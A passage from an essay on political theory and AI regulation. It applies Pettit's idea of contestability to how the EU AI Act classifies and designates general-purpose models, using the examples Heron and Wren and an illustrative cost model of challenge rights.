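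Every government interferes with people by taxing and punishing them, and Pettit asks what would keep this interference from being arbitrary. His answer is contestability, meaning that power is non-arbitrary to the extent that the people under it can effectively challenge its use. Consent can't be the test, because no law has everyone's actual agreement, and if silence counts as agreement, every law passes. In later work he compares citizens to authors and editors. They write the law indirectly by voting, and they also need to be able to edit it by objecting to particular decisions.

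Pettit sets three conditions for an official decision to be open to challenge. Officials must decide for reasons that people can dispute, people from every group must have a way to object, and objections must go to a forum that will hear them properly and can act on them.

| Condition | The company that makes Heron | The hospital worried about Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to dispute | The Commission must explain why it rejected the arguments | If the Commission does nothing, it has no decision to explain |
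| A way to object | The notification, and then the General Court | A letter |
| A forum that can act | The Court can annul the decision | The Commission may designate Wren but doesn't have to |

Pettit's theory gives a reason to let the hospital challenge the classification, even if the Commission isn't doing anything to it. Pettit thinks private parties can dominate people as well as governments can, and that the state should protect people from private domination. Wren's developer decides how much risk the hospital runs, and nothing obliges the developer to consider the hospital's interests, apart from whatever general law applies after something goes wrong.

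In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that people who lose a challenge should be able to put the result down to bad luck rather than a hostile will working against them. A company just over the threshold can probably accept its classification in this way if someone has considered its evidence fairly. This is much harder for people who never had a hearing.

John McCormick, an American political theorist, objects that Pettit relies too much on judges and experts, who tend to come from the elite, and too little on institutions that ordinary citizens control. The platform cases support part of this criticism, because the challengers were companies that could pay for years of litigation. More rights to challenge classifications might therefore mostly help big developers, unless the law reserves some of those rights for the public.

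### What each exception costs

A right of challenge helps a developer with an unusual model, but it can make the rule less certain for everyone else. Suppose 100 models are above a threshold and 20 of them don't belong there. If the threshold is conclusive, 20 developers carry a needless burden and all 100 know where they stand. If the law allows challenges, and officials judge nine out of ten correctly, the result depends on who files one:

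- If all 100 developers do, officials rightly release 18 models and wrongly release 8 that need watching.
- If a strict standard of proof discourages everyone except those 20 and another 10, officials rightly release the same 18 and wrongly release only 1.

The first system does more harm than good if missing a dangerous model is more than 2.25 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. For the second, the figure is 18 times. These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense for the law to put the burden of proof on the company. They also make the strict standard look slightly better than it is, since it would probably deter some developers who have good arguments but can't afford lawyers.

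The loss of predictability is smaller than it looks, because in the EU a challenge doesn't suspend the duties. Heron's makers can plan to meet them from 23 May without counting on a successful challenge. They bear some extra cost, but they always know what they currently have to do.

Designation disrupts developers' plans more than rebuttal does, because a developer that deliberately stays below 10^25 FLOP can still face the full set of duties. The Act limits the surprise by starting those duties only when the Commission informs the developer. The developer still can't budget for them in advance, so Hayek would dislike this power much more than the right to rebut a presumption. Designation protects the people who gain least from that right.

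Legislators could let the public request a designation by adapting a rule from EU environmental law. Since 2023, at least 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each, have been able to ask an EU institution to review an act or omission that they believe breaks environmental law. Environmental organisations could already do so. A similar rule for AI could require the Commission to give a reasoned answer to a request to designate Wren, while leaving the decision to the Commission. A developer's rivals might organise some of these requests, and each one would take up the time of officials who have little to spare. But Wren's developer already risks designation, so a public request would add only a little to its uncertainty.
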